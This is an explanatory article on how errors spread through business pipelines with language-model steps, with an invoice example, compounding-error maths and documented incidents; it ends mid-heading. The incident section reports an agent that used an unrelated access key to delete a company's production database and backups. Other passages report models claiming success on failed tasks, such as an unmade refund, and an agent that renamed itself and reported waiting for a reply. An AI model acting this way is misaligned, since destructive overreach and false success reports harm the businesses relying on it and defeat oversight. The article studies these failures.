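# Error propagation in business pipelines that contain language model steps

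## How a pipeline with language model steps works, and what a silent failure is

Error propagation occurs when a wrong result in one part of a system spreads to the parts that depend on it. Engineers have long studied it in electronics and ordinary software. It now matters for office work because firms have begun to build language models into the software that handles their invoices, insurance claims, refunds and reports. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue or answer the text it receives. It can do tasks that nobody has managed to write exact rules for, such as finding the total on an invoice with an unfamiliar layout.

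A pipeline is a fixed sequence or graph of steps in which each step's output is the next one's input. Code steps use ordinary software for tasks such as adding figures, looking up an order or sending a payment, and they give the same output whenever they get the same input. Model steps call a language model for tasks such as pulling an amount out of a scanned page or sorting a complaint by urgency. A model step's output can change from run to run and is sometimes wrong, and a wrong output usually looks just like a right one.

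*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) examined 6,003 public templates for n8n, a tool in which users build automations by connecting boxes on a screen. The most common arrangement around a model step, at 27%, was control logic both before and after it. In that arrangement, the model's output goes straight into more software without a person reading it first.

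### An invoice, from scan to payment

Take a firm that receives 10,000 supplier invoices a month and handles each of them in six steps:

1. A model step reads the scanned invoice and extracts the supplier, the amount and the date.
2. A code step finds the matching purchase order and compares the amounts.
3. If the amounts differ, a model step decides whether the mismatch is acceptable.
4. A code step computes the tax and posts the entry to the accounts.
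5. A model step writes a short note for the employee who approves payments.
6. Once the employee has approved, a code step releases the payment.

Suppose a supplier bills €4,150 before tax, for an order of that amount, and the first model step reads the 1 as a 7. It returns €4,750, a well-formed number in the right field. The code step finds the purchase order, correctly computes a difference of €600 and flags a mismatch. But the next model step receives only the extracted figure and the text of the order, without the scan, and its instructions allow reasonable surcharges. The order mentions express delivery, and the step returns "acceptable".

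Code then applies 20% tax to €4,750. It posts €950 of tax instead of €830, and a total of €5,700 instead of the €4,980 the supplier asked for. The last model step writes a fluent note explaining that the invoice exceeds the order by €600 because of express delivery. The approver, who has forty more notes to get through, approves the invoice, and the supplier is overpaid by €720. Every code step did what its programmers intended, and the log shows six successful steps.

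Although the firm is invented, its pipeline has an ordinary design. One template that Tang and colleagues studied closely takes invoices that users upload to a chat channel and converts them to text. Anthropic's Claude model then extracts the fields from the text. Code repairs the format, checks for duplicates, compares the result with existing records and sends ambiguous cases to a person. Tang and colleagues point out that these checks do not fully validate the extracted fields against the original invoice. A misread amount would therefore pass if it didn't look suspicious.

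*Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) reports that one system for extraction, the first step, got 94% of fields right overall and 91% for the individual lines of the invoice, which vary more in layout. The system's output passed 93% of consistency checks, such as whether net amount, tax and rounding add up to the gross amount. The firm above extracts only one amount, so it can't run that sum check. These figures are more than a year old, and current models probably do better. But even if the amount were wrong on only one invoice in 200, the firm would start 50 cases a month with a wrong figure.

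### Why the same input can give different outputs

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. For each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it converts the scores $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. The setting $T$ is the temperature. If the second digit of the amount can only be "1" or "7", and "1" scores 2 points higher, the model step would output the 7 about 12% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 2% of the time at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of drawing the highest-scoring token approaches 100%. Most interfaces skip the draw at a setting of zero and pick that token directly.

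Even at temperature zero, a model step on a shared server is less repeatable than a code step. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this to the way computers add numbers. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which varies with traffic, affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Other customers' requests can therefore shift the scores slightly, and when two tokens are almost tied, a slight shift is enough to change which one is chosen. Everything the model writes afterwards then builds on a different token.

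Thinking Machines sent one open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected it, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change also slowed processing. In a separate test with a smaller model, it lengthened a job from 26 seconds to 42. A firm that rents a model over the internet cannot make this change itself and depends on its provider to make it.

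Both birthplaces are correct, so outputs can vary without being wrong. When the output is wrong, the error may be random or systematic. A random error differs between runs. For example, the model step might misread €4,150 on an invoice as €4,750 once, but read it correctly on most other tries. A systematic error recurs on the same input. If the supplier's typeface has a 1 with a long upstroke, the step may read €4,750 every time. Repeating the step can therefore expose random errors but not systematic ones. Making the model perfectly repeatable doesn't make it more accurate, because any error it makes on an input will recur whenever it reads that input.

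An error rate alone does not show how many of a model's errors recur on every run and how many occur only on some runs. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* and measure repeatability separately. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks, one of general assistant work and one of simulated customer service. They scored each task as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of successful runs. The score is 1 when a model always succeeds or always fails at the task, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Four successes in five runs give a score of 0.36. The average score across tasks was low for every model, including the newest, even though the temperature was set to zero wherever the provider allowed it. Firms cannot set it to zero for reasoning models, which write out intermediate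 working before they answer.

Those tasks involve many actions in a row, so small differences can grow. A single extraction step should be more consistent, and systematic errors probably make up a larger share of its mistakes. *Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing* (2025), a benchmark of invoice reading, found that models did markedly worse on the IBAN, the long string of letters and digits that identifies a bank account, than on any other field, even with clean invoices. A weakness tied to a kind of field, or to one supplier's layout, tends to cause the same errors every month.

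### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, all of which everyday speech calls mistakes. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

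In the invoice case, the error is the figure of €4,750 in the pipeline's records, and the failure is the payment of €5,700. The fault is harder to identify. It could be a smudged scan, the model's weakness with that typeface, or the designers' decision to let a model step accept mismatches without access to the scan. The definition allows for this because someone has to judge what the cause was, and the answer will depend on what the firm can change. A fault can also lie dormant, as the weakness with the typeface does until an invoice in that typeface arrives.

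Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never become failures. If the third step had returned "not acceptable", a clerk would have opened the scan, seen the 1 and corrected the record, so the error would not have become a failure.

Language models complicate one part of this older scheme. Conventional integrity checks confirm that a stored item has not been corrupted since the system wrote it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that an intact item can still be wrong, because its correctness depends on its meaning and origin. The €4,750 would pass an integrity check because the database holds it exactly as the model step produced it.

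Failures also differ in whether anyone notices them. A loud failure produces a visible error, for instance when a program crashes or the next step rejects a date in the amount field. It causes a delay, but somebody can then process the invoice by hand. A silent failure is a wrong result that the pipeline delivers as a success, with no alarm, crash or rejection. The firm learns of the €720 only if the supplier reports it or an auditor happens to check that invoice.

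*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measures how often failures are silent in simulated customer service. It compares the model's closing message with the database in 9,876 published test runs by eight families of recent models. In a typical silent failure, the model says that a $686 refund has gone through, but the database has no record of it. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, the model claimed success in 45% of those in the airline setting, 47% in retail and 3% in telecoms. These 616 silent failures make up about 6% of all runs. The telecoms figure may be low because the simulated customer could check the result independently, though Advani cautions that one such setting cannot establish the cause. On a second benchmark, older models had to record a verdict on their own work, and the verdict was "success" in 75.8% of the failed runs that had one. Benchmark tasks are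 harder and more unusual than processing most invoices, so none of these percentages transfers to a particular firm. They do show that silent failures can be a large share of all failures, and that the share depends heavily on the setting.

Software around the model can also turn a loud failure into a silent one. Wang and colleagues searched the logs of 58 failed runs of a multi-agent research system. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had crashed the coordinating program, and the surrounding software still issued a final answer that no model had produced. Builders sometimes choose similar behaviour. Of the 5,383 error-handling settings that Tang and colleagues counted in the n8n templates, 1,575 made a step keep producing output even when its normal output was missing, and only 111 were steps that halt the workflow with an error. Continuing is sensible when the missing item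 is optional, but when it is the amount on an invoice, continuing suppresses the error that would have alerted someone.

### Pipelines, agents and how common they are

Much of the research just described concerns agents. An agent is a language model that calls software tools in a loop until it judges the task complete. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* distinguishes agents, which choose their tools, the order in which they use them and when to stop, from workflows, which follow a path set by their designers. A fixed pipeline can also use an agent within a single step. An agent told to "process this invoice" might skip the purchase order, an error the six-step pipeline rules out. Findings about agents therefore apply better to pipelines when they concern a wrong output that later steps accept than when they concern a badly chosen action.

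Business systems tend to follow a fixed sequence of steps, even when their builders call them agents. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about 86 systems in production or pilot use. Sixteen of the 20 teams had defined the sequence of tasks in advance. One team's system for automating insurance claims always looks up coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then searches for risks. The researchers also asked survey participants how many steps their system runs before a person intervenes. Of the 60 answers, 68% were about ten or fewer, and 47% were fewer than five.

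These numbers are better evidence of what such systems look like than of how many there are. The respondents came largely through events and the researchers' professional networks, the data are from April to November 2025, and Pan and colleagues decline to treat them as fixed estimates of prevalence. Evidence on adoption across the economy is thinner. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) cites a Deloitte survey in which 74% of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, and 21% said they had mature rules for governing them. The 74% figure is the companies' own forecast, and Deloitte sells advice on the subject.

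The n8n templates showed less human supervision than the survey did. In 68% of them, a model's output could lead to an outside action, such as an email or a database entry, with no human approval step that Tang and colleagues could detect. Only 2.8% had such a step. Public templates are often demonstrations, and a company may add approvals before using one. The survey drew on teams whose systems already served users, so they had reason to be careful, and what it counts as "intervention" can be looser than formal approval. The invoice pipeline would meet even the stricter standard of formal approval, because an employee approves every payment after five steps, but that employee relies on a note that a model wrote from the wrong figure.

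## Reported incidents

In March 2026, CNBC described two failures in a report on what it called "silent failure at scale". A drinks maker's system misread holiday labels and ordered excess production. At another company, a refund agent began granting refunds against company policy. CNBC named neither firm. The drinks case may not have involved a language model, since labels are usually read by image-recognition software. The refund agent almost certainly used one, since it had to read customers' requests and decide on refunds.

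In both cases, as with the overpaid invoice, the wrong output was a routine instruction, with nothing in it to make the next step reject it. Both firms are anonymous, so outsiders can't verify what happened. Six other cases from 2025 and 2026 are better documented, with evidence that includes source code, official inquiries and letters that governments have made public.

### Contracts marked for cancellation

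The closest of the six incidents to a true pipeline involved a script that sorted contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals. In February 2025 an executive order gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body that Elon Musk then ran, assigned the VA review to Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in government or health care. He started on 17 March and wrote the first version of the script the next day. The investigative newsroom ProPublica (2025) obtained the code and the contracts it had flagged, and showed them to half a dozen experts in AI and procurement.

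For each contract, the script called a language model twice. The first call extracted details such as the contract number and total value. The second determined whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the VA could cancel. Both calls included only the first 10,000 characters of the document, about 2,500 words. Lavingia told ProPublica that he had to use an older model because the VA already had a contract for it.

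The first step valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The same wrong value on hundreds of contracts points to a systematic error. Sometimes the model took an irrelevant number from the page, or an amount from an outdated version of the contract. A code step could have looked up the correct figures in a public database of federal spending.

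The second step went ahead even when the first had found nothing. For one contract, the model entered "not found" in every field and then marked it for cancellation because it had no evidence that the contract involved direct clinical support. The contract paid for the upkeep of ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients. The same happened to several contracts for office internet service. Lavingia revised the instructions along the way, but ProPublica found that the only revisions in response to past errors dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag, not those it had wrongly flagged.

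The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and Lavingia gave VA employees a list with those at the top. He says that nobody cancelled a contract without human review, and that staff later corrected the wrong amounts. The VA says that its contracting experts and senior staff review such decisions several times. Employees told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. One recalled that in an earlier round, before Lavingia arrived, they had only a few hours to justify keeping a service.

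The VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts. ProPublica matched at least two dozen of the cancellations to the script's list, including a contract to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research. A match does not prove that a model error caused the cancellation, since the reviewers may have had other reasons. The VA has not released enough detail to determine the cause. ProPublica later quoted Scott Amey, a lawyer at the watchdog Project on Government Oversight, who said that the VA's "stonewalling" left no confidence that anyone had done the necessary checks.

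ProPublica published its findings on 6 June, about eleven weeks after Lavingia wrote the first version of the code. He had posted a version online in late March, so anyone could have read it for most of that time.

### Recruits sorted by résumé

An AI tool's labelling error sent some new recruits at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) to the wrong training, according to NBC News' *ICE error meant some recruits were sent into field offices* (2026). ICE was trying to hire 10,000 officers by the end of 2025. Recruits with police experience took four weeks of online training, while the rest had to attend an eight-week academy course that covered immigration law and handling a gun. The tool sorted recruits into these groups by their résumés. It labelled anyone whose résumé contained the word "officer" as experienced, including compliance officers and people who wrote that they hoped to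 become ICE officers.

The next step used the label, so recruits without police experience reached field offices after only the short course. The tool had put most applicants in the experienced group. That might have looked suspicious in another organisation, but it fitted what managers expected, because the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, says that the vast majority of its new officers are experienced.

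The error came to light more than a month into the hiring drive, and ICE began to review résumés by hand. The department said that the "technological snag" affected about 200 hires, all of whom then took the full course, and that nobody had gone on enforcement duty without appropriate training. The account of the error comes from two anonymous officials, who called the tool AI, which does not necessarily mean a language model. The tool reportedly treated every "officer" alike, which looks more like keyword matching, since a current language model would rarely confuse a compliance officer with a police officer.

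### An invented football match

In the West Midlands Police case, people rather than code passed the wrong output from one step to the next. On 16 October 2025, a safety advisory group, which advises the local council on public events, advised Aston Villa to give visiting fans no tickets for its football match in Birmingham against the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv, as the police preferred. After public criticism, the group's chair asked the police for a written report of their intelligence so that the group could reconsider the matter on 24 October.

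A police force's written report said that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK was against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but there was no such match. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) gives the findings of the chief inspector of constabulary, who oversees the inspection of police forces in England and Wales. Someone in the force told his inspectors that the false claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an assistant built on a language model.

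Some of the report's material never went through the force's dedicated structure for validating intelligence, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. One officer told the inspectors that the force had then used the report as the source for its key media messages.

The invented match can't have caused the original ban, because it first appeared eight days after the decision, but other AI output may have come earlier. The parliamentary inquiry report *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (Home Affairs Committee, 2026) traces several claims about disorder at a 2024 match in Amsterdam to Copilot. A letter that a police commander sent to the group's chair on 10 October already contained some questionable claims from an AI search. Cooke found that officers did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies when they briefed the group on 16 October, though he thought these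 would have been in the commanders' minds. He concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force's assessment, with officers expecting trouble from Maccabi fans and overstating the evidence for it.

Some of the errors were human. The written report also claimed that 5,000 officers had policed the Amsterdam match, but Dutch commanders gave the inspectors a figure of 1,200. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, later admitted that the 5,000 figure was a "professional assumption". An AI-generated error is hard to notice among human errors that support the same conclusion.

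The Sunday Times questioned the report's accuracy on 23 November. On 1 December, the Home Affairs Committee asked about the West Ham match. Guildford attributed its inclusion to "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January he told the committee that the force did not use AI and blamed a Google search. He wrote to correct himself six days later, about eleven weeks after the report went to the safety group. The committee accepted that he had not known the truth on 6 January, but found that others in the force had. The episode damaged trust and weakened Guildford's position. On 14 January the home secretary said she no longer had confidence in him (UnHerd, 2026).

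### False references in a government report

Errors entered Deloitte Australia's review at a step that should have changed only the form of a text. The consulting firm had reviewed the software behind the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules that Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) applies to people on unemployment benefits. DEWR had agreed to the use of a language model to analyse code. In a letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte (2025) disclosed that its staff had also used AI tools for two other tasks just before delivery. They gave the tools a full list of sources and the draft citations, and used them to complete and format the citations in the required style. They also used AI tools to shorten an existing summary of a court case.

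The final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited two nonexistent books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five pages. It also attributed a nonexistent article to another academic and gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney. Its summary of the court case contained errors, and according to Fortune (2025), the report included a fabricated quotation from the judgment. False references like these have an author, a publisher, a year and page numbers, so checking only their format does not catch them.

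Deloitte gave two accounts of its own review that are hard to reconcile, and outsiders cannot tell which is closer to the truth. In September the firm wrote that staff had checked the AI output in line with its policies and had caught some errors but not all. In a letter of apology six weeks later, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

Chris Rudge, a Sydney University researcher in health and welfare law, found the problem and alerted the media. By the time a journalist put the evidence to DEWR and Deloitte on 22 August, seven weeks after the report's date, Crawford had confirmed that she never wrote the books. That afternoon Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the department, asked Deloitte for an explanation by the end of the day (Rishniw 2025, *Urgent response requested*).

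Rishniw complained in September that Deloitte had described the errors as poorly transcribed citations and had never told DEWR that AI was responsible. She demanded repayment of the last instalment, A$97,587. According to CFO Dive, Deloitte refunded that instalment of a contract originally worth about A$440,000.

Deloitte maintained that none of the corrections affected its findings or recommendations. It sent a new version on 26 September after what it called a comprehensive independent review. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) has since had another round of corrections, dated 3 February 2026, which may be unrelated to AI.

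### Two failures that people noticed at once

On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings. Aquino (2026) describes the incident in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, an article on IBM's news site based on an interview with the company's founder, Jeremy Crane. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and was doing a routine job in a test environment when a login credential didn't match. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access key, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to send the delete command to the company's hosting provider. The key allowed any operation, the provider didn't require confirmation, and the deletion also erased the backups.

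All this took nine seconds. Crane was at his computer and soon began receiving texts because systems were going down. PocketOS's customers were without reservation records and new sign-ups, and thirty hours later he was still working to restore service. The damage was far greater than one misread invoice would cause, and irreversible actions like this need their own safeguards. But the failure was obvious without anyone having to look for it, and no later decisions were based on the belief that the database was intact.

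Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents within a week in early March 2026. In one, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours, as Roytburg reported in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026). AI's part in the incidents is still in dispute. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document Amazon had prepared for an internal meeting. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting.

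Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company called the cause "unrelated to AI", arguing that its systems should have limited the effect of an engineer's mistake. In the older terminology of faults and errors, Amazon is choosing one of several faults as the cause. The outdated page, the tool's inference, the engineer's trust in it and the missing safeguard were all necessary to the outcome as Amazon describes it. As in the other cases, the error went unnoticed until the last step, and it was noticed then only because the final action damaged something that shoppers were using.

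NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported that Amazon responded with a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems, with two reviews for each change. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. According to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, an outage on 2 March, in which checkout showed wrong delivery times, led to about 120,000 lost orders and 1.6 million errors. These figures can be attributed to an AI error only if that was the outage in which the engineer followed the tool's advice.

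| Case | What went wrong | What followed | Time unnoticed | Who noticed | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VA contracts, 2025 | Wrong values; cancellation flags based on the first pages | Staff received a list; at least two dozen flagged contracts ended | Up to 11 weeks; staff corrected some errors earlier | Reporters with a source | Unknown |
| ICE recruits, 2025 | "Officer" taken as police experience | Recruits took the short course | Over a month | Not public | Full course for about 200 hires |
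| West Midlands Police, 2025 | Invented match | Match entered a report to the safety group | About 5 weeks; 11 until the force admitted the source | Press and members of parliament | Loss of public trust; home secretary's confidence in the chief constable |
| Deloitte Australia, 2025 | Invented references; faulty case summary | Report went to the client and then online | 7 weeks | An academic, through the press | A$97,587 refund |
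| PocketOS, 2026 | Agent deleted the live database | Hosting provider carried out the command | Seconds to minutes | The founder and customers | More than 30 hours of disruption |
| Amazon, 2026 | Wrong advice from an outdated wiki, in one incident | Engineer acted on it | Outage visible at once | Shoppers and staff | AI's share disputed |

### What the record can show

These cases show that wrong output from AI tools can pass through organisations with competent staff and formal review, and can stay there for weeks. They also show some of the routes it takes. They don't show how often this happens, and the sample is badly skewed.

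All four named silent failures involved public bodies. Governments have to answer to parliaments and release letters under freedom-of-information laws, and reporters cultivate their employees as sources. Deloitte's errors became public because its client published the report, where an expert in the field could read it. Outside experts don't see a private firm's supplier invoices. CNBC reported the two silent failures inside private companies without naming either firm.

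Some errors become public because a customer has enough at stake to pursue them. Air Canada's chatbot gave a bereaved traveller wrong information about refunds, and the traveller brought a legal claim and won. A supplier who is overpaid by €720 has no such reason to publicize the error.

This skew distorts any comparison between loud and silent failures. If the public heard of one in 50 loud failures and one in 5,000 silent ones, a record with equal numbers of each would mean that silent failures were 100 times as common. Nobody knows the real rates, so press reports can't show how common each kind is relative to the other.

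The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms from AI, has the same problem because it relies heavily on published reports. For example, it lists the NBC News story on ICE under a heading that includes the word "allegedly". A rise in its entries could come from more failures, more use of AI or more journalists covering the subject.

Even a well-documented case rarely yields an error rate. The VA script flagged more than 2,000 contracts, but calculating a rate would require knowing how many contracts it read and how many flags a careful reviewer would reject. At ICE, the 200 misdirected hires equal 2% of the hiring target of 10,000, but this is not the tool's error rate because the tool sorted applicants, many of whom ICE may never have hired.

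Whether an incident involved AI can also be uncertain. West Midlands Police twice denied using AI before admitting it, and DEWR learned from a letter to another department what had caused Deloitte's errors. Without outside pressure, both cases might have been recorded as clerical mistakes. Conversely, the tool in the ICE case could have been a plain keyword filter that people called AI.

Company surveys cover more firms but don't measure errors directly. MarTech's *Bad AI customer agent bots are a growing brand risk* reports that 74% of enterprises that had deployed AI customer agents rolled them back after governance failures. Surveys can't count errors that the respondents' firms haven't found, so a firm whose agent granted improper refunds for a year without anyone noticing would count among the successes. Many survey figures also come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject.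 IBM's research institute, which Aquino cites, found that 55% of organisations were developing or deploying what it calls an agentic AI operating model, and IBM sells both AI agents and tools for governing them. The figure may still be accurate, but vendors choose the questions in their surveys.

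## How errors accumulate from step to step

Press reports rarely yield an error rate, but a firm can measure how often each of its own model steps goes wrong, and simple arithmetic then gives a first estimate for the whole pipeline. Suppose a pipeline has $n$ steps and each gives the right output with probability $p$, whatever happened at the other steps. Of the cases that come through the first step correctly, a share $p$ also comes through the second, so both steps are right with probability $p \times p$. Each further step multiplies the result by $p$ again:

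$$P(\text{all } n \text{ steps right}) = p^n$$

If each of $n$ steps is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of at least one error is $1 - p^n$. If the steps differ in accuracy, the product $p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$ replaces $p^n$.

The invoice pipeline has three model steps. Suppose the extraction is right 99% of the time, the decision on mismatches 98% and the note to the approver 99%. Code steps count as 1, provided the programmers made no mistakes. Then

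$$0.99 \times 0.98 \times 0.99 = 0.9605$$

and about 395 of the month's 10,000 invoices contain at least one error. With error rates this small, adding them up (1% + 2% + 1%) gives almost the same answer.

This calculation assumes the mismatch decision runs on every invoice. If only one invoice in five needed it, the total would fall to about 238. Errors also don't always cost the firm money. For example, a badly worded note leaves the amount unchanged, though it may mislead the person who approves the payment.

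Three steps do limited damage at these rates. Longer chains are less forgiving:

| Each step right | 3 steps all right | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 94% | 82% | 67% | 13% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

Giving the model fewer things to do can improve the odds of a correct result. In *Less Is More*, Narasimhan (2026) uses the formula to explain why. An agent that must make four tool calls in a row, each right 90% of the time, gets all four right in only 66% of cases. Narasimhan also tested three ways of turning plain-English requests into searches of program code. With the larger of two Qwen models, the results were right in 58% of trials when the model only filled in a short form and code built the search from it, and in 25% when the model worked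 as an agent with several tools. The models were old and small by current standards, and compounding may explain only part of the gap.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that errors at different steps are independent, that all cases are equally difficult, and that no later step repairs an earlier error.

Errors at different steps are often not independent, because the same smudged scan can cause errors at more than one step. With the earlier error rates of 1%, 2% and 1%, 400 invoices would be affected if the errors never fell on the same invoice, and only 200 if they overlapped as much as possible. The formula's 395 is close to the worst case for those rates. Shared errors lower the total here, but they are a problem when a firm relies on several models to check each other. The multiplication doesn't require independence if the firm measures each step on cases that every earlier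 step got right. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this point in its reliability bound. In practice, this means testing each step inside the pipeline as well as on a separate set of sample invoices.

Unequal difficulty also makes the formula too pessimistic. In a hypothetical longer pipeline with 20 model steps, 90% of invoices are clean, and each step handles those correctly 99.9% of the time. The other 10% are messy, and each step handles those correctly only 90% of the time. The average accuracy per step is 98.9%, and raising that average to the 20th power predicts errors on about 1,970 of 10,000 invoices. The actual number would be about 1,060, with some 880 of them among the 1,000 messy invoices. A firm that knew only the average would overestimate its errors and would not know that most of them were on messy invoices.

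### Right once and right every time

A firm usually estimates $p$ from a test in which the model tries each case once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, examines how much such a test can miss. It tests 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that differ in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

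The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when the scoring required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and the variants. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%. All five scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough, so their failures were mostly random. A single successful demonstration is therefore little evidence of how often a model fails.

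These rates do not apply to invoices, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models had already answered incorrectly. The distribution of the errors is more relevant. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. A pipeline that begins with a scanned page therefore starts with the kind of task on which the models were least reliable, and every later step depends on the result.

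### Why small gains lengthen chains so much

Researchers first used the multiplication rule as an argument against language models. In a 2023 debate, the AI researcher Yann LeCun showed a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model builds its answer one token at a time. If every token carries a fixed risk of an irreparable mistake, a long enough answer is almost sure to go wrong.

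Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, make similar assumptions and turn the argument round. They ask how many steps a model can take before its chance of a perfect run falls to some level $s$. Setting $p^H = s$ and taking logarithms gives

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For $p$ close to 1, $\ln p$ is almost exactly minus the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length of the feasible chain. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of a perfect run drops to one half after 69 steps, and at 99.9% it does so after 693. A gain of 0.9 percentage points per step, which would be barely visible on a benchmark chart, therefore makes the feasible chain ten times as long.

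Each doubling of the number of steps a model can complete requires a smaller gain in accuracy per step. For a 50% chance of success, accuracy per step must rise from 50% to 71% to go from one step to two, but only from 99.86% to 99.93% to go from 512 steps to 1,024. Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests of short tasks can make progress look slow while the length of the tasks models can complete grows exponentially.

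A 50% chance of handling a case without error is too low for paying invoices, and the number of steps a pipeline can have falls quickly as the required success rate rises. A firm that wants 95% of its cases free of errors can have at most five steps if each is 99% accurate, or 51 if each is 99.9% accurate. Most of the production systems that Pan and colleagues surveyed ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in. For 99% of ten-step cases to be free of errors, each step must be right 99.9% of the time.

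With a better model, the firm can therefore keep the pipeline as it is and have fewer wrong invoices, or hand over more steps to the model and have about as many as before. Better models reduce errors only in firms that don't use the whole improvement to add more model steps.

### When later steps can correct an error

The assumption that nothing ever repairs an error is too gloomy for some pipelines. Suppose that each step turns a right record into a wrong one with probability $q$, and corrects a wrong record with probability $r$. Write $w_k$ for the probability that the record is wrong after $k$ steps. After one more step the record can be wrong in two ways. It may have been wrong already and stayed so, with probability $w_k(1-r)$, or it may have been right until this step spoiled it, with probability $(1-w_k)q$. Adding them gives

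$$w_{k+1} = q + (1-q-r)\,w_k$$

and, for a record that starts out right,

$$w_n = \frac{q}{q+r}\left(1-(1-q-r)^n\right)$$

As $n$ grows, the last term shrinks towards zero and $w_n$ levels off at $q/(q+r)$, where corrections keep pace with new errors.

With an error rate of 2% per step and no recovery, 33% of records are wrong after 20 steps ($1 - 0.98^{20}$). If each step corrects 10% of the errors it receives, 15% are wrong, and if each corrects 30%, about 6% are. After 100 steps, 87% of records would be wrong without recovery, but still only about 6% with a 30% correction rate. Even mediocre recovery can therefore reduce errors more than a better model does, since cutting the error rate $q$ from 2% to 1% without recovery would leave 18% of records wrong after 20 steps.

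Whether a pipeline can recover from an error depends on what its later steps receive. In the invoice example, the mismatch step does not receive the scan, so it cannot discover that the 7 was a 1, and $r$ for that error is close to zero. If the step received the scan, $r$ would be higher. The formula describes only the record's final state. If a code step pays the supplier while the record is wrong, correcting the record later does not bring the money back.

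There is little evidence on how often models recover from errors in practice. Of the 95 failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues studied in detail, half had gone wrong by the time the run was 18% complete, which left plenty of time to recover. A deviation was flagged in 31% of the runs, but the response did not remove the error in any of them. In another run they describe, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some files. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

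These numbers do not give a value for $r$, because a collection of failures omits runs in which an agent caught its mistake and finished the job, and because a language model did the annotating. They do suggest that a designer shouldn't assume a high recovery rate just because many steps follow the error.

### Whether errors lead to more errors

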